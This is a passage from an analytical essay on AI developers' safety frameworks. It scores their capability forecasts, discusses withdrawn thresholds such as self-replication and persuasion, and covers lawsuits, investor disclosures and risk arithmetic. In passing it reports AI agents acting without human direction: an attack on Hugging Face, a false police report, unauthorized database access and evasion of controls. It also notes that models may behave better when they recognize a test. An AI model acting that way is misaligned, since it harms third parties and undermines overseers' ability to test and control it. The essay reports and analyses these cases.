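Developers do make forecasts, though mostly outside the thresholds. In the introduction to its current policy, Anthropic describes a situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and less careful ones set the pace. It writes that this has not happened yet but "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it". This reasoning follows the cost-loss rule, but Anthropic states neither the probability nor the cutoff.

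Other forecasts are specific enough to compare with what happened.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023: the ASL-3 requirements might become relevant within a year or two | Anthropic activated them 20 months later, as a precaution |
| OpenAI, April 2025: the company would update its framework before any model reached Critical | Astra reached Critical in 2026, while OpenAI was still revising the framework |
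| OpenAI, June 2025: its models were approaching High in biology | OpenAI treated a model as High the next month, as a precaution |
| Anthropic's leaders, as of February 2026: a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years | Anthropic said it had met the one for automated research nine months later |

Three of the four forecasts came true, but the companies that made them also decided whether their models had reached the thresholds, which makes the record less impressive. OpenAI's June notice came so close to the event that it was more an announcement than a forecast. A forecast that something "might become relevant" would have been hard to prove wrong. OpenAI was clearly wrong about its own schedule, where it expected too little.

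The February 2026 forecast is the most interesting, since Anthropic reworded the threshold twice before declaring it met. Both changes made the threshold harder to reach, so they don't explain why the forecast came true. But "a reasonable chance" is too vague to score properly, because Anthropic's leaders could have meant 30 percent or 70 percent. One common scoring method squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting an event that happened as 1. The penalty would be 0.49 for a forecast of 30 percent and 0.09 for one of 70 percent.

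Outside forecasters have mostly done worse. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on other subjects, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September.

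So when a developer says its models are approaching some ability, outsiders should take the claim seriously and perhaps discount it slightly. Todd's comparison doesn't support similar trust in what developers say about harm. In 2024, Karnofsky wrote in his primer for the Carnegie Endowment that even the most powerful models couldn't yet pose catastrophic risks from weapons or cyberattacks. That was a judgment about ability, and within a year or so Anthropic could no longer rule out that its models could help with weapons. No developer has a comparable record of forecasting how often people would use such an ability to hurt anyone.

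### Thresholds that developers withdrew

A fair measure of how many of a company's worries came true has to include the thresholds it has withdrawn. If a company sets ten thresholds, withdraws four, and then builds models that reach three of the remaining six, the share is half under its current framework. On the original list, it is at least three in ten, and could be as high as seven in ten if models have also passed the four that the company stopped checking.

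Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to spread copies of itself and keep them running without human help. Reaching it would have triggered ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded the threshold to a checkpoint, which calls for more tests and faster work on safeguards but doesn't require the safeguards themselves. The company explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and had since concluded that the ability, at the level it first described, didn't require ASL-3.

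The 2023 threshold was thus partly a placeholder. Anthropic demoted it after changing its mind about how dangerous it would be for models to copy themselves, not after finding that they never would. It would be a mistake to read the threshold as a prediction of catastrophe or its demotion as proof of a false alarm.

In March 2025, two months before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. It had found that dangerous abilities don't appear in distinct groups, and it promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same revision added a threshold to the list, for help to state weapons programs.

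OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework the next month was more controversial. The company had tested models for the ability to manipulate people before releasing them. It now handles this danger through its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its models for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded a nonprofit that detects AI-manipulated media, called it a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models, and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, objected that persuasion might be extremely dangerous to some people, such as children or those under authoritarian governments. An anonymous safety researcher at another organization defended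 OpenAI, saying that terms of service were a reasonable way to handle a danger that is vaguer than a weapons attack and hard to test for in advance.

The anonymous researcher's argument is a good reason to manage the danger differently, but it concerns how well anyone can measure persuasion, not how likely persuasion is to do harm. Experiments by researchers at Cornell and MIT had already found that conversations with a chatbot could lead people to question conspiracy theories, so the ability is real and can be useful. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies downgrading risks just as their models approach them. Persuasion could be an example, but it's impossible to tell from the removal alone whether OpenAI had stopped worrying about persuasion or had come to find the threshold inconvenient.

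### Are the frameworks advertising?

Calling a product dangerous can help sell it. A model that can break into a well-defended browser is probably also very good at ordinary programming, and customers can infer that. On this view, the frameworks are marketing that exaggerates what the products can do.

Critics who accuse the industry of acting out of self-interest often charge it with hypocrisy. In August 2026, dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published an open letter about the dangers of advanced AI. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* reports that the consumer group Public Citizen attacked them for issuing the warning after years of trying to block regulation. Its AI policy director, JB Branch, said in a Public Citizen statement that the companies could not fight meaningful rules and then "cry for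 help" when dangers they had helped create arrived. Branch's complaint makes sense only if the dangers are real, so it conflicts with the theory that companies exaggerate them as marketing.

Several predictions of the marketing theory fail. Karnofsky described pressure inside Anthropic against crossing a threshold, because doing so would have been expensive, and the company interpreted its threshold for new biological weapons narrowly when it assessed Mythos Preview. A company that wanted to exaggerate would welcome every crossing. It would also avoid outside testers, but OpenAI let Irregular test Astra, and the firm confirmed that the model was much better at hacking than its predecessor. Dropping persuasion as a category would also have been odd, since many customers would pay for a product that changes minds.

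A weaker version of the theory is still plausible. Companies choose how prominently to announce a result, and the publicity can be valuable even when the result is accurate. Todd's finding that company leaders expected slightly too much is also consistent with modest exaggeration. But the models' break-in at Hugging Face wasn't part of anyone's marketing.

### Are they a confession?

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want a court to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one they had on the day of filing. They also want to stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable ones without human control. The plaintiffs rely on California's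 Unfair Competition Law and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance.

The advocacy groups' case against the AI companies depends heavily on what the companies know. The groups argue in their complaint that the companies assign "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to extremely destructive outcomes, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that in 2025 Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, and that Elon Musk warned of "civilization destruction" in 2023. Matthew Platkin, the former New Jersey attorney general who filed the suit, said the companies "must match their rhetoric with action", according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*.

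Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the attack on Hugging Face, then describes other incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database. News reports on the complaint describe executives' warnings, resignations by worried employees and incidents in which AI agents acted on their own, but they don't mention the safety frameworks.

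Executives' statements are better evidence of an admission of danger than the frameworks are. Amodei's one-in-four estimate of a bad outcome is a forecast, while a threshold only specifies what a company will do if a model reaches it. But his figure covers a wide range of bad outcomes over no fixed period, and it doesn't estimate the harm from any model Anthropic sells. A chief executive can think the technology may end badly and still believe, rightly or wrongly, that the current product is safe enough.

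If the plaintiffs did rely on the frameworks, the companies could use them too. A published threshold for biological weapons shows that a company foresaw the danger, which helps the plaintiffs. It also shows that the company planned for it, which helps answer the complaint's charge that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm.

An earlier lawsuit came closer to using a framework against its author. In Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Hawaii resident explained why he had asked a federal court in 2025 to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could demonstrate the safety measures it had itself called for. He cited the April 2025 revision as one of several abandoned commitments, saying it eliminated guardrails against misinformation. That overstates the change, since OpenAI moved persuasion to other policies. OpenAI replied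 that regulating AI was a political question for Congress and the president.

In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) found the November suit credible in its evidence that AI systems had evaded controls but speculative in its claims about existential threats. This distinction is useful because a court can examine incidents that have happened, whereas the forecasts are opinions, even when company leaders hold them.

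If a court treated companies' written warnings as confessions, the safest legal strategy would be to write down fewer of them. The plaintiffs can answer that being candid about a dangerous product shouldn't excuse it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs one of the plaintiff groups, argued in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* that AI companies should answer for threats to public safety like any other industry.

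### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and companies that sell shares must tell investors what could go wrong. The complaint cites a filing of 10 November. In that filing, Athrappully reports, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry might be able to cover.

This is a statement about the size of the possible loss, not an admission that the loss is likely. Suppose all insurers together could pay 100 and the incident would cost 1,000. At a probability of 0.01 percent, the expected loss is 0.1, but the insurers couldn't honestly promise to cover the full cost. Companies also have a legal reason to warn investors about unlikely disasters, because they may be sued if they leave one out and it happens.

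Anthropic told the same regulators that it had met its threshold for automated research. That disclosure is much more informative because it was a claim that something had happened, and investors could sue if it was misleading.

### Do they show that the danger is in hand?

Developers tend to present their frameworks as reassurance. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities in Astra, it added that its framework "has already guided us through other capability transitions", and gave its preparations in biology the year before as an example.

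OpenAI has made a similar argument in court. Florida sued the company in June 2026 for allegedly misrepresenting the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that OpenAI responded that it had paused training of its most capable models and would not resume without additional safeguards. In effect, the company argued that the court should not impose restrictions because it was already being cautious. President Trump has also encouraged companies to police themselves on safety.

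Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that by adding the competitor clause in 2025, the company was signaling that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone". Bogen thought it was useful for companies to explain how they manage risk, but pointed out that they can avoid some of their promises by deciding which models count as frontier models. OpenAI had just released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

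A published framework is not enough to reassure a reader, because it doesn't establish that the thresholds cover the right dangers, that the company notices when a model reaches them, or that the safeguards work. Anthropic had no threshold for the hacking ability that worried it most in Mythos Preview, and it failed to notice for almost a year that its classifiers for biological weapons were off in some contractor chats.

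The best argument against the view that the danger is under control comes from Anthropic's own policy. The company writes that it can't commit to following its recommendations for keeping catastrophic risks low across the industry unless others follow them too. It also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models.

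### When a model reaches the threshold

When a developer announces that a model has reached a threshold, it is reporting an ability the model already has rather than a hypothetical one. For harm to occur, someone would still have to misuse the model, get past the safeguards and carry out an attack.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, there is a 20 percent chance that someone will try to use it for an attack this year, a 5 percent chance that they will get past the safeguards, and a 30 percent chance that the attack will then succeed. The chance of a successful attack is 0.03 percent (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.3). The other figures below change only the chance that the model has the ability, the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, or both.

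| | With safeguards | Without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that the model has the ability | 0.03% | 0.6% |
| The model certainly has the ability | 0.3% | 6% |

Confirming that the model has the ability raises the developer's estimate of the chance of an attack tenfold if there are no safeguards. But with safeguards, the confirmed model is only half as dangerous as the uncertain model without them. People who are alarmed only when a developer announces that a threshold has been crossed would therefore worry about the less dangerous model.

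Many announcements don't confirm that a model has the ability in question. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it couldn't rule out the ability, so the probability that the model has it could be well below 100 percent. If that probability were 33 percent, the chance of a successful attack with safeguards would be about 0.1 percent.

The calculation changes when the model itself is the danger, because nobody has to decide to misuse it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote that agents could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". In this case, the 20 percent would be how often the model attempts something harmful. A developer can try to measure that in tests, although a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it.

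Declaring a threshold crossed normally describes only the present, but the threshold for automated research is the exception. Anthropic counts a doubling in the pace of progress even if it only expects one, and requires that continuing the trend "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration". It also warns that faster AI research could make every other danger on its list develop very quickly. So when Anthropic declared that threshold met in November 2026, it was forecasting AI progress, but not how many people would be harmed.
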